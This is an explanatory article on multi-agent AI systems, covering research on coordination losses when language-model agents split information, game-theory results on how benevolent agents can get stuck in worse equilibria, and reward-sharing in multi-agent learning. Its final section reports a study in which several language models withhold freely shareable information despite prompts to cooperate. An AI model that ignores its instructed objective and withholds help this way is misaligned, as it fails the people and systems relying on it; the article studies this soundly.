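Sun and colleagues ran every puzzle type 50 times with each of 11 models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; DeepSeek-V4-Pro; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick; Microsoft's Phi-4; and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In a control condition, one agent received both partial views and had to combine them.

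| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and maps | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Networks and family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Schedules, seating plans and other constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

A single agent that had to combine the two views did almost as well as one given the complete puzzle, so 80% to 86% of the loss came from the conversation. The loss was largest on path puzzles, probably because one wrong square makes every later step wrong, while a wrong answer to one question about a family tree doesn't affect the other answers.

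More capable models lost less by working in pairs. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 when paired with a copy of itself. The two models that did slightly better in pairs on the constraint puzzles were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Four ways a conversation fails

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations and grouped them into four types of failure. None of these requires an agent to hold anything back on purpose, unlike the withholding of free help discussed in a later section.

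1. An agent states something that neither view supports, such as the false walls in the street-map example.
2. Nobody asks for a missing fact. Two copies of GPT-4o mini spent seven turns on a logic puzzle announcing clues to each other without asking a single specific question, and got 1 of 12 entries right.
3. The agents never write down their combined picture. In one maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed the first step, its partner agreed, and they ended the conversation there.
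4. The partner doesn't rework the answer before the pair submits it. In another maze, one agent drew a combined map with a wall at a certain square, proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation in the same message.

Two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults. A language model labelled the faults. Four human experts also labelled a sample of 100 conversations, and their agreement with the model ranged from moderate to substantial, depending on the fault.

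Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to name the source of every quantitative claim, ask a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and show their own recalculation before accepting an answer. These instructions recovered 38.3% of the tax (±14.1 percentage points). The agents took fewer turns (15.9 on average instead of 18.2) but wrote 43% more text. Without the instruction to recalculate, the recovery fell to 9.9%.

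A change of prompt cannot make a model better at mazes, so the part of the tax that the new prompt removed must have come from how the agents talked. More than half of the tax remained. The experiment also tested only pairs of agents on artificial puzzles, and a pair editing a program together would rarely have a complete set of facts to write out.

Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352 together, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932. When the two models were paired with each other, they scored 0.756 or 0.706, depending on which spoke first. Both scores are about twice that of the GPT-4.1 nano pair but well below that of the GPT-5 pair.

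### From two agents to a hundred

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided information among up to 100 agents and gave them 30 computing tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks only require agents to combine partial results. For example, each agent finds the largest number in its own list, and the team then compares those numbers. The middle level requires exchanges between neighbours, and the hardest may require facts from every agent, as in sorting one long list split among them. The agents could choose what to send and to whom.

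For comparison, a single agent received the entire input. Liu and colleagues define the cost of coordination as the share of the single agent's success that the team loses:

cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

The table gives their results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run.

| Task level | One agent | Team of 2 | Loss | One agent, larger input | Team of 50 | Loss |
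|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine partial results | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| Exchange with neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Reorganise everything | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

The input grows in proportion to the team, so each member always has the same amount to read. A single agent therefore has 25 times as much to read when compared with a team of 50 as when compared with a team of two. The single agent does much worse with the longer input, but the team of 50 does worse still. This is evidence against the idea that a team can handle a task simply because the task is too large for one agent's memory.

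The exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate summary, Liu and colleagues give GPT-OSS-120B an average success rate of 34.4% in pairs, but the team-of-2 column above averages 61.7%. The lower figure would make the average loss for pairs about 61% instead of 31%. Their measure is also strict, because it counts the share of agents that submit the right answer. A team in which one agent found the answer but failed to convince the others would score close to zero, even though a user who asked that agent would get the right answer.

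Agents often had most of what they needed. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, earned 88.0% in partial credit but submitted fully correct answers only 62.0% of the time. In 37% of the runs examined for faults, at least one agent answered too early. One agent submitted a total of 208 after hearing from 28 of 100 agents, when the correct total was 114. In 30% of these runs the agents could not agree, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated (a run could have several faults). Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, the third model, succeeded on only 8.2% of tasks overall.

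Some teams developed a leader without being told to. This suits a search for the largest number, where every agent can report to one leader. On the hardest tasks it made results worse because the leader received more data than it could process, so a leader is useful only while it can check what it receives.

### Adding more opinions

The agents in a team can also all get the same question and the same information. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. The agents spoke in a fixed order, each read everything said so far, and the first agent gave the final answer. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

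The small models did worse whenever they worked in teams. For the large ones, Li and colleagues report that accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added. The harm was greatest on algebra and formal logic questions. In one such comparison, the large Llama model's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one. Extra agents did less harm on philosophy questions, which depend more on knowledge.

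To test whether long discussions were simply too long for the models to follow, Li and colleagues padded every discussion with neutral text until all had the same length. The large Qwen model still did best on abstract algebra with a mid-sized team, scoring 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. This suggests that the content of the discussions mattered, not only their length.

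But these figures come from only 17 questions, each asked three times. The three percentages represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the rise is six answers and the fall is four. The finding that teams of small models do worse is more convincing than any claim about exactly where performance peaks, because it draws on results from several subjects.

Agents in such discussions can also give up answers they had worked out correctly in order to agree with the group, as Shehata and Li (2026) found in work cited by Li and colleagues. Because every agent reads every message, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the team size.

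### Would stronger models change the result?

None of the four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent evidence from Kim and colleagues covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 100 web-search tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 45 tasks alone and 48 in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 36 alone and 50 in its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 34 and 48. These comparisons slightly favor the teams, because the researchers picked the best of four team architectures after seeing the results. GPT-5.2 solved only 39 tasks in the hybrid architecture.

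Better models could make teams more or less useful. Sun and colleagues found that capable models lose less when they have to talk to each other, which should make teams work better. This is purely a benefit when information is spread among agents that cannot pool it. But capable models also need less help, which is consistent with the small gain for GPT-5.2. If a single agent could do the whole job anyway, improving it may remove the reason for having a team.

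### What separates tasks that gain from tasks that lose

A task's difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a team does worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance Agent and PlanCraft got similar scores, 0.407 and 0.419, but teams gained up to 80.8% on Finance Agent and lost up to 70.0% on PlanCraft. The scores also can't independently predict how teams will perform, because the researchers based them partly on how much teams had lost.

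Whether agents could finish their parts without waiting for each other mattered more. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and neither needs the other's findings until both have finished. In Minecraft, the next move depends on the current inventory, so splitting the moves among agents adds messages and saves no time.

The parts must also be easy to put back together. To find the largest number in a list divided among a hundred agents, each agent can report the largest number in its part, and any of them can compare the reports. Sorting the list is harder, because a number's final position depends on the numbers the other agents hold. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the relative drop in success from a single agent to a pair was about three times as large on tasks that required a full reorganisation as on tasks that only required combining results.

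Limiting who talks to whom can help large teams. If everyone in a team of a thousand agents read every message, the agents would spend most of their time reading. Li and colleagues report that Qian and colleagues (2025) arranged agents in a network where each passed information only to those next in line. Performance improved as the network grew to hundreds or even thousands of agents, though the gains eventually levelled off.

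Teams of agents have also succeeded at large software projects. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described porting it with about 50 agent workflows. Porting suits a team because agents can often translate separate files at the same time, and because the existing program shows what the new one should do, so tests can catch many mistakes without relying on another agent's opinion. A finished port shows that many agents can complete a large job together, but not that they did better than a single agent, or a much smaller team, would have done with the same total budget.

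## Can benevolent agents end up worse off than selfish ones?

The teams in the last two sections lost time or accuracy because their members had to exchange information or work around each other. Benevolent agents can also do badly even when they know everything that matters and moving takes no time or effort, because none will take a first step that hurts another.

Suppose two robots exchange files, and each can use an old format, A, or a new one, B. A robot that uses B can read both formats, but a robot that uses A can read only A. Each cell gives robot 1's payoff first.

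| | Robot 2 uses A | Robot 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Robot 1 uses B** | 4, 0 | 5, 5 |

A selfish robot always chooses B, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other robot chooses A, and 5 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. Two selfish robots therefore get 5 each, and their total of 10 is the highest possible.

Suppose both robots start with A and are fully benevolent (α = 1), so each tries to maximize the total. A robot that switches alone gains 1, but the other loses 3 and the total drops from 6 to 4. So neither switches, and each gets 3, whereas selfish robots would each have got 5.

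Partly benevolent robots can get stuck too. When both use A, each robot values the outcome at 3 + 3α. If it switches alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, which it values at 4. It stays with A if

3 + 3α ≥ 4, or α ≥ 1/3.

"Both B" remains an equilibrium at every weight, because a robot that goes back to A alone lowers its own payoff by 5 and the other robot's by 1. So benevolence adds a bad equilibrium without removing the good one. Only benevolent agents can get stuck in this game, whereas selfish agents could also get stuck in the stag hunt described earlier.

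Whether they do depends on where they start and what they expect. Suppose two fully benevolent robots choose at the same time, and each thinks the other will use A with probability p. Using A gives an expected total of 6p + 4(1 − p), and using B gives 4p + 10(1 − p), so A is better only if p is more than 3/4. Robots with no reason to expect A would choose B, but robots shipped with A installed might well keep it.

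Biologists have studied a similar problem. In W. D. Hamilton's theory, an animal helps a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the animal's own loss, so relatedness corresponds to α. *Comparative statics of games between relatives* shows that this mutual concern can harm both relatives. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, which is enough for them to get stuck at A.

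### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

The format game has only two players. Researchers have mostly used congestion games to study how much benevolence can harm larger groups. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route or the machines a job needs. The delay on each resource depends on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on its resources. In a linear congestion game, a resource with x users has a delay of ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative constants.

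The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium has the lowest possible cost, and a value of 2 means the worst one has twice that cost. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest ratio among its games.

With selfish players, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is 2.5. Caragiannis and colleagues extended this result to players who all have the same benevolence weight. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, convert their formula to the weight used here:

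price of anarchy = (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

It rises from 2.5 at α = 0 to 2.8 at α = 1/2 and 3 at α = 1. The formula is also an upper bound, so no equilibrium of fully benevolent players in such a game can cost more than three times the minimum.

### Why the price rises

Chen and colleagues describe a three-player game that reaches this bound exactly. In a version with machines, three agents stand in a circle, and each owns a slow machine and a fast one. A slow machine takes 2 minutes per user, so if three agents use it, each waits 6 minutes. A fast machine takes 1 minute per user. An agent can run its job either on its own two machines or on the slow machines of both other agents and the fast machine of the next agent in the circle.

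If everyone stays at home, each job takes 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, and the three jobs take 9 minutes in total. If everyone goes out, every slow machine has two users, so each job takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes and the total rises to 27.

Suppose all three agents are out and one considers coming home. Its slow machine already has two visitors and its fast machine has one, so its job would take 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. It would save a minute, but the visitor on its fast machine would lose one. On the slow machines, each of the other two agents would lose 2 minutes in one place and save 2 in another. The total would stay at 27, so a fully benevolent agent has no reason to move.

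A selfish agent comes home to save itself a minute. It does better at home whatever the others do, so three selfish agents always reach the best total of 9.

At exactly 2 minutes per user, the benevolent agents are indifferent between moving and staying. If the slow machines took 1.9 minutes per user, coming home would save an agent 0.9 minutes but delay another by a full minute. Fully benevolent agents would then prefer to stay out, and would still waste almost as much time. The table shows how the slow machines' speed changes the result.

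| Minutes per user on slow machines | Total if all stay home | Total if all go out | Ratio | "All out" is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | α ≥ 0 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 21 | 2.8 | α ≥ 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 3 | α = 1 |

Coming home always takes one minute of another agent's time. The more an agent cares about that minute, the larger the saving it will give up to avoid taking it, so more wasteful arrangements can last. Chen and colleagues explain the general result the same way. One player's change of plan affects many others, so when players care about those others, more arrangements are stable.

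The additional stable arrangements can also be good. When α = 1, all players want to minimise the same total, so the arrangement that minimises it is always an equilibrium, which may not be true with selfish players. Chen and colleagues prove that the total in the best equilibrium of a linear congestion game is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. More benevolence therefore improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium, even though it weakens the guarantee for the worst.

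### Splitting a bill

Benevolence can do much more damage when agents share the cost of something. Suppose ten agents split the price of a server that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them all equally well. Each pays 2. An agent that moves to the cheap server alone pays 1 and so saves 1, but the other nine must cover its old share of 2. At α = 1/2 the agent counts their loss as 1, which cancels its saving, so it stays and the group keeps paying 20 instead of 1.

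Selfish agents would all leave the expensive server, since it costs each of them at least 2 and the cheap one costs at most 1. Fully benevolent agents would stay however much it cost, because an agent that leaves alone adds the price of a second server to the group's bill. Chen and colleagues show that with n agents, the price of anarchy in such games is n/(1 − α). For ten agents, that is 10 if they are selfish (α = 0), 20 at α = 1/2 and 100 at α = 0.9, and there is no limit at α = 1.

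In other games, benevolence doesn't change the worst case. Suppose one robot can guard room 1 or room 2, and another can guard room 1 or stay idle. If the first guards room 1 and the second stays idle, they cover one room. Neither can increase coverage by moving alone, but they would cover both rooms if both moved. Chen and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games of this type, the price of anarchy is 2, whatever weights the agents have.

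### Where benevolence helps

Benevolence looks better when each agent chooses just one resource and all agents choose from the same set. Suppose two agents can each use machine 1, which takes 1 minute per user, or machine 2, which always takes 2.1 minutes. Two selfish agents both use machine 1 and wait 2 minutes each, 4 in total, because moving would add 0.1 minutes to an agent's own wait. But if one moved, the other would save a minute and the total would fall to 3.1. An agent moves if its benevolence weight exceeds 0.1.

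For linear games of this kind, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α) if all agents have the same weight, so it falls from 4/3 to 1. Chen and colleagues also consider groups in which a share s of the agents is fully benevolent and the rest are selfish. They show that the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2s)/(3 − s).

This is 4/3 when nobody is benevolent, 1.2 when half the agents are, and 1 when all are.

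These results assume that each agent makes a definite choice. Suppose instead that ten agents pick at random among ten identical machines that take 1 minute per user. Their waits add up to 19 minutes on average, compared with 10 if each agent used a different machine. Because the others pick at random, every machine has the same expected crowding, so an agent has no better choice however much it cares about the others. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that with random choices the price of anarchy stays at 2 or more at every level of benevolence.

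Benevolence also helps when there are very many players and each has a tiny effect. Suppose thousands of drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road because it is never slower, so every trip takes 60 minutes. A benevolent driver adds α times the delay it causes others to its own travel time when choosing a road. At α = 1/2, two thirds of drivers take the narrow road and the average trip takes 46.7 minutes. At α = 1, half do, and the average is 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

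For linear delays and tiny players, Chen and colleagues give a limit of

4/(3 + 2α − α²),

which again falls from 4/3 to 1. For a much wider range of delay functions, the limit is 1/α.

### When one agent's move is enough

*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) identifies two conditions that together ensure more benevolence never increases the total delay at equilibrium. First, it must be possible to get from any arrangement to any other by changing one agent's choice at a time, without the number of users on any resource ever moving away from its final value. Second, each additional user of a resource must add at least as much to the total delay as the one before. Under these conditions, fully benevolent agents always reach the lowest total delay.

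Games in which all agents choose one resource from the same list meet the condition about moving one agent at a time, but the machine game does not. To get from "all out" to "all home", each slow machine has to go from two users to one, but the first agent to come home raises the number of users on its own slow machine to three. Things get worse for someone before they get better, so a benevolent agent won't make that first move alone.

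The harm can be small even when the condition fails. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players choose among four resources, and a bad equilibrium appears only at α = 0.75. Its cost is 16, compared with 15 for the best arrangement.

Milchtaich also points out that the price of anarchy is set by the worst game for each value of α, which can be a different game each time, as in the table of machine speeds. When the slow machines take 1 minute per user, "all out" is an equilibrium for both selfish and benevolent agents, and more benevolence doesn't make it any worse. So although the formula rises with α, a particular group won't necessarily do worse if its members become more benevolent. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of the effect in the real world.

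*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) reports the more reassuring result that greater concern for others can lower a group's payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable. At stable equilibria, the payoff rises or stays the same.

The format game, for example, has a third equilibrium when α is above 1/3, in which each robot chooses at random. Each picks A with a probability of 92% at α = 1/2 and 75% at α = 1, and the expected total falls from 5.7 to 5.5 between these two values of α. But the robots are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium for long, because if either became slightly more likely to use A, the other would do best to use A every time.

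"Both A" and "both B" are stable, with totals of 6 and 10 however large α becomes. The result seems best read as describing a group that stays at one equilibrium while its concern gradually grows. Robots that start out selfish settle on B and stay there if they later become benevolent, but robots that are benevolent from the start can settle on A, and the result doesn't rule that out.

### Mixing benevolent and selfish agents

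Real systems may contain agents from several makers, some benevolent and some not. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) shows that such a group may have no equilibrium. In its example, three selfish agents and one fully benevolent agent choose between two identical resources. The delay on each is 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

1. If two agents use each resource, all of them wait 8 and the total is 32. The benevolent agent moves to the other resource, because three users with a delay of 9 and one with a delay of 4 make 31.
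2. A selfish agent among those three now waits 9. It would wait only 8 if it joined the agent on the other resource, so it moves.
3. Two agents again use each resource, and the benevolent agent moves once more.

If all four use the same resource, a selfish agent leaves to cut its delay from 11 to 4, so the mixed group never settles. Four selfish agents would settle at a total delay of 32, and four benevolent ones at 31. The mixed group alternates between these totals, so its delays are no worse than those of selfish agents. The harm comes from the endless moving, which matters if a move takes time or fuel.

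The example depends on the delay growing unevenly, with the second user adding 4 and the third only 1. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that when delays are linear, an equilibrium always exists and agents that keep making improving moves eventually reach one. When agents choose whole paths through a network, an equilibrium may not exist even if delays grow with the square of the number of users.

These guarantees assume that each agent cares equally about all the others. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) lets agents care more about some than about others. With linear delays, an equilibrium still exists if concern is always mutual and no agent cares more about another than about itself. If only one of these conditions holds, there may be no equilibrium, as Bilò shows with three-player games.

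Uneven concern also raises the price of anarchy, which can reach 17/3 (about 5.7) as long as no agent cares about another more than itself. That is almost twice the limit for agents that all care about each other as much as themselves. It can get this high even if every agent cares about each of the others either fully or not at all, as members of a clique might. Cliques whose members also act as a single player raise further problems, which are covered in a later section with harmful agreements.

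### Putting others first

The benevolence weight is at most 1, but Caragiannis and colleagues also considered agents that count others more than themselves. In linear congestion games, the price of anarchy is 3 if agents count others and themselves equally. It rises to 5 if they count others three times as much as themselves, and it grows without limit as their concern for themselves approaches zero.

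Too much benevolence can make outcomes worse even in the simple games where everyone picks one resource from the same list. The price of anarchy in these games falls from 4/3 when agents are selfish to 1 when they count everyone equally, then rises as they count others more than themselves. It reaches 4/3 again when they count others 7/3 times as much as themselves.

*From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games* (Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi, 2008) shows that adding links to a network can raise costs for two users who each give more weight to the other's cost than to their own. At first, user 1 sent 2 units of traffic and user 2 sent 1, each over its own link. The researchers then added fast links that let each user divide its traffic between its own link and the other's. When both users gave the other's cost a weight of 0.9 and their own a weight of 0.1, user 1's cost could rise from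 0.952 to 1.247 and user 2's from 0.323 to 0.430.

These costs fit a pattern in which the users have nearly swapped links. User 1 sends all its traffic over user 2's link, and user 2 sends about nine tenths of its traffic over user 1's. Neither switches back to its own link, because that would slow the traffic of the user it cares about most. Adding capacity to a network can make selfish users worse off too, an effect known as Braess's paradox. This network also has an equilibrium in which the users ignore the new links and lose nothing.

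Azad and colleagues use the term "paradox in cooperation" for a benefit. In one network, where user 2 was completely selfish, user 1 lowered its own cost by becoming more concerned about user 2. This happened when user 1 gave user 2's cost a weight between about 0.87 and 1, so it counted user 2 at least six times as much as itself. Azad and colleagues observed the effect only where there were several equilibria. Parallel links have just one equilibrium as long as each user counts the other less than itself, so an agent designer has little reason to rely on this benefit or to fear the swap there.

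### Can the agents talk their way out?

In the format game, the machine game and the server example, no agent can improve matters by changing its action alone, but the agents could do so by changing their actions together. The obvious remedy is to let them agree on a joint move.

In the format game, one message is enough to get both robots to switch to B. If one proposes the switch, the other has no reason to doubt it, because both want to maximize the same total. They don't need a binding promise, since each wants to use B once it expects the other to do so. They also don't need much trust, since a fully benevolent robot will switch if it believes there is more than a 25% chance that the other will too.

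Communication may even be more useful to benevolent agents than to selfish ones. Selfish drivers could agree to split evenly between the wide road and the narrow one, but those on the wide road would soon break the agreement because their trip would take 60 minutes and the others' only 30. Fully benevolent drivers would keep to it, because the arrangement with the lowest total travel time is always an equilibrium for them.

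The agents still have to find a better arrangement before they can agree on it. Thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion combinations to choose from. Exchanging proposals also takes time, and agents may misunderstand them, as the language models in the previous section often did.

Shared advice, such as recommendations from a traffic app, doesn't remove the worst case either. Chen and colleagues prove that their bound for linear congestion games also covers players who follow a common signal of this kind, and the worst outcome can still be as bad as it was without the advice. If an app told all three owners in the machine game to go out, a fully benevolent agent that expected the others to obey would have no reason to stay at home. All three would also follow advice to stay at home.

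## How much self-interest should a cooperating agent have?

An agent's designer can choose how much weight the agent gives to its own results and how much to everyone else's. Worst-case theorems like those in the previous section can't show which weighting works best for a particular job. So researchers have built agents with different mixtures of motives and measured how well each group does.

### Firefighters that lend bulldozers

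Nicholas Jennings and his colleagues began this work in the 1990s. In *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (1997), Jennings and Campos described agents that make their own decisions but draw resources from, and supply them to, a wider community. They reported good results for the individual agents and the whole system. Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested a principle of this kind on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse.

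Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, varied the mixture directly. Their agents choose the action that maximises

w × own benefit + (1 − w) × others' benefit.

The formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who judged social choices by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. At w = 0.5, an agent counts everyone equally, which corresponds to a benevolence weight of α = 1. At w = 0.25, it counts others three times as much as itself.

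The agents were six "firebosses" in a simulated park, each with its own region and one, two or three bulldozers. A fireboss with a fire could ask another to lend it a bulldozer. A loan saved land in the borrower's region but left the lender's region exposed if a fire broke out there, and asking took time even if the other fireboss refused.

Suppose lending a bulldozer would save the borrower 10 hectares and make the lender lose an expected 4. Each agent gives weight w to its own land and 1 − w to the other's. The borrower asks for the bulldozer when 10w > 4(1 − w), which means w > 0.29. The lender agrees when 10(1 − w) > 4w, which means w < 0.71.

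| Type of agent | w | Asks? | Lends? | Net land saved (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfless | 0 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Selfish | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |

In the simulation, groups of balanced agents also lost the least land, averaged over 12 runs with two to six fires each. Selfless agents never asked for help, so they missed it even when it was available. Selfish agents wasted time asking other selfish agents, who always refused. The differences shrank when every agent had plenty of bulldozers.

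Agents with a social tendency did better in the simulation than in this example, at least for the park as a whole. Individually, they did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings explain that scarcity made a loan worth asking for, but others would have lost too much by granting it, so the agents lost time on failed requests. But the individual figures come from a single sample agent, which may be why they don't match the total.

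In the example, a selfish borrower and a selfless lender would also complete the loan. This may explain why adding a few selfish agents to a selfless group reduced the total loss, since the group then had members who would ask for help. But a selfish agent would also ask for a bulldozer that saved it 4 hectares and made the lender lose 10, and a selfless lender would agree. As the share of selfish agents rose, selfless agents' own results quickly got worse. Balanced agents held up better because they refused loans that would make them lose more than the borrower saved.

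### Adjusting the weight to the situation

Hogg and Jennings then gave each agent a controller that changed the agent's weight according to how many bulldozers it had and how dangerous the fire was. These agents lost less land than balanced or selfish ones, and in some conditions individual performance improved by almost half. The controller also chose which neighbours to ask and how many to consider, which saved thinking time, so changing the weight may explain only part of the gain.

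Agents that also learned which neighbours usually agreed did better still. A single learner among selfish agents gained little, because nobody was worth asking.

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, simulated agents that had weekly tasks to do for a team but sometimes received an outside offer that conflicted with one of them and usually paid more. An agent that abandoned its task imposed a cost on the whole team and got less valuable tasks later. To make some agents more loyal than others, Glass and Grosz gave them "brownie points" for keeping their commitments and varied how much these points counted relative to money.

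In some conditions, a moderate level of loyalty brought better results than an extreme one. This makes sense when teammates can take over each other's tasks. Suppose an agent gives up a task worth 10 for an offer worth 16, and an idle teammate takes over the task at an extra cost of 3 to the team. The team's total rises from 10 to 23, and an agent that never abandons a task would miss this gain.

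### Dividing a reward between self, team and system

The firebosses had a formula for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, agents instead learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, so a designer can change their motives by changing whose results count towards it. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, call this mixture an agent's credo:

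reward = ψ × own result + φ × team average + ω × average of all agents,

where the three weights add up to 1.

They first tested credos on 25 agents in five teams that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Agents with ω = 1 learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result in this game. Agents that cared only about their own team often learned to cooperate with outsiders too, though they received no share of the outsiders' rewards.

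Full sharing did less well in Cleanup, a game with a river and an orchard. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning the river, which earns nothing. Radke and colleagues put six agents in three teams of two and ran each of 21 credos eight times. For four of these credos, the table gives the average reward per agent and the weight an agent puts on another agent's reward when its own has a weight of 1.

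| Self, team, system | Weight on teammate | Weight on others | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |

Purely selfish agents did worst, but agents with some self-interest earned 33% more than agents that shared everything. Radke and colleagues call this credo's 0.2 weight on an agent's own result "slight" self-focus. It is larger than it sounds, because an agent's own result also counts towards the average of all agents, so it gets two and a half times the weight of any other agent's result.

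In a typical trial with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked about 700 apples each. With the 0.2/0.8 credo, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. That would average 400 across all six agents, well above 305.5, so some of the other trials probably went less well.

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone had earlier found something similar in a cooperative task, where groups did best if agents kept some preferences of their own about how to do it.

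### Why a fully shared reward is hard to learn from

Under full sharing in Cleanup, every agent would have earned more if two of the four cleaners had become pickers. The reward therefore favored the right behavior, but the agents failed to discover it. Radke and colleagues suspect that each agent had trouble telling what its own actions had contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

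To see how it slows learning, suppose an agent tries a new route that brings in one extra apple per round on average. Every agent's harvest also varies by chance, independently and by the same amount. If the agent's reward is its own harvest plus α times everyone else's, the luck of N − 1 other agents is mixed in. The number of rounds it needs to notice the improvement is then proportional to

1 + (N − 1)α².

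With six agents, an agent that shares everything needs six times as many rounds as a selfish one. An agent with α = 0.4 needs only 1.8 times as many.

Purely selfish agents have the opposite problem. Cleaning the river mostly helps other agents, and at α = 0 the cleaner gets no reward for their extra apples. As α rises, the benefit of cleaning becomes easier to detect and the benefit of a better picking route harder. At α = 0.4, the ratio of signal to chance variation for each benefit is still about three quarters of its best value.

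Radke and colleagues propose credit assignment as a hypothesis but did not test it separately. If they are right, the best mixture depends partly on the learning method, and a better method could make full sharing work. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) changes how agents update their behaviour so that steps towards individual and collective goals are compatible. It reports better results than existing methods in Cleanup and other games.

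### When helping is free

Designers of language-model agents usually state the objective in a prompt, but the agents may not act on the motives they are given. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a setting where agents lose nothing by helping.

Ten agents, all copies of the same model, hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and for free. A sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate.

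A purely selfish agent would have no reason to share or withhold information, because sending it doesn't affect the agent's own revenue. Any benevolence weight above zero makes sharing the better choice. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once completes about 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, so agents did not have to work out what to ask for. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so agents could not withhold anything. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the program's 204.

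| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

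OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini do well only when replies are automatic, so they seem able to do the work but unwilling to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answers requests but is poor at making them or at submitting tasks.

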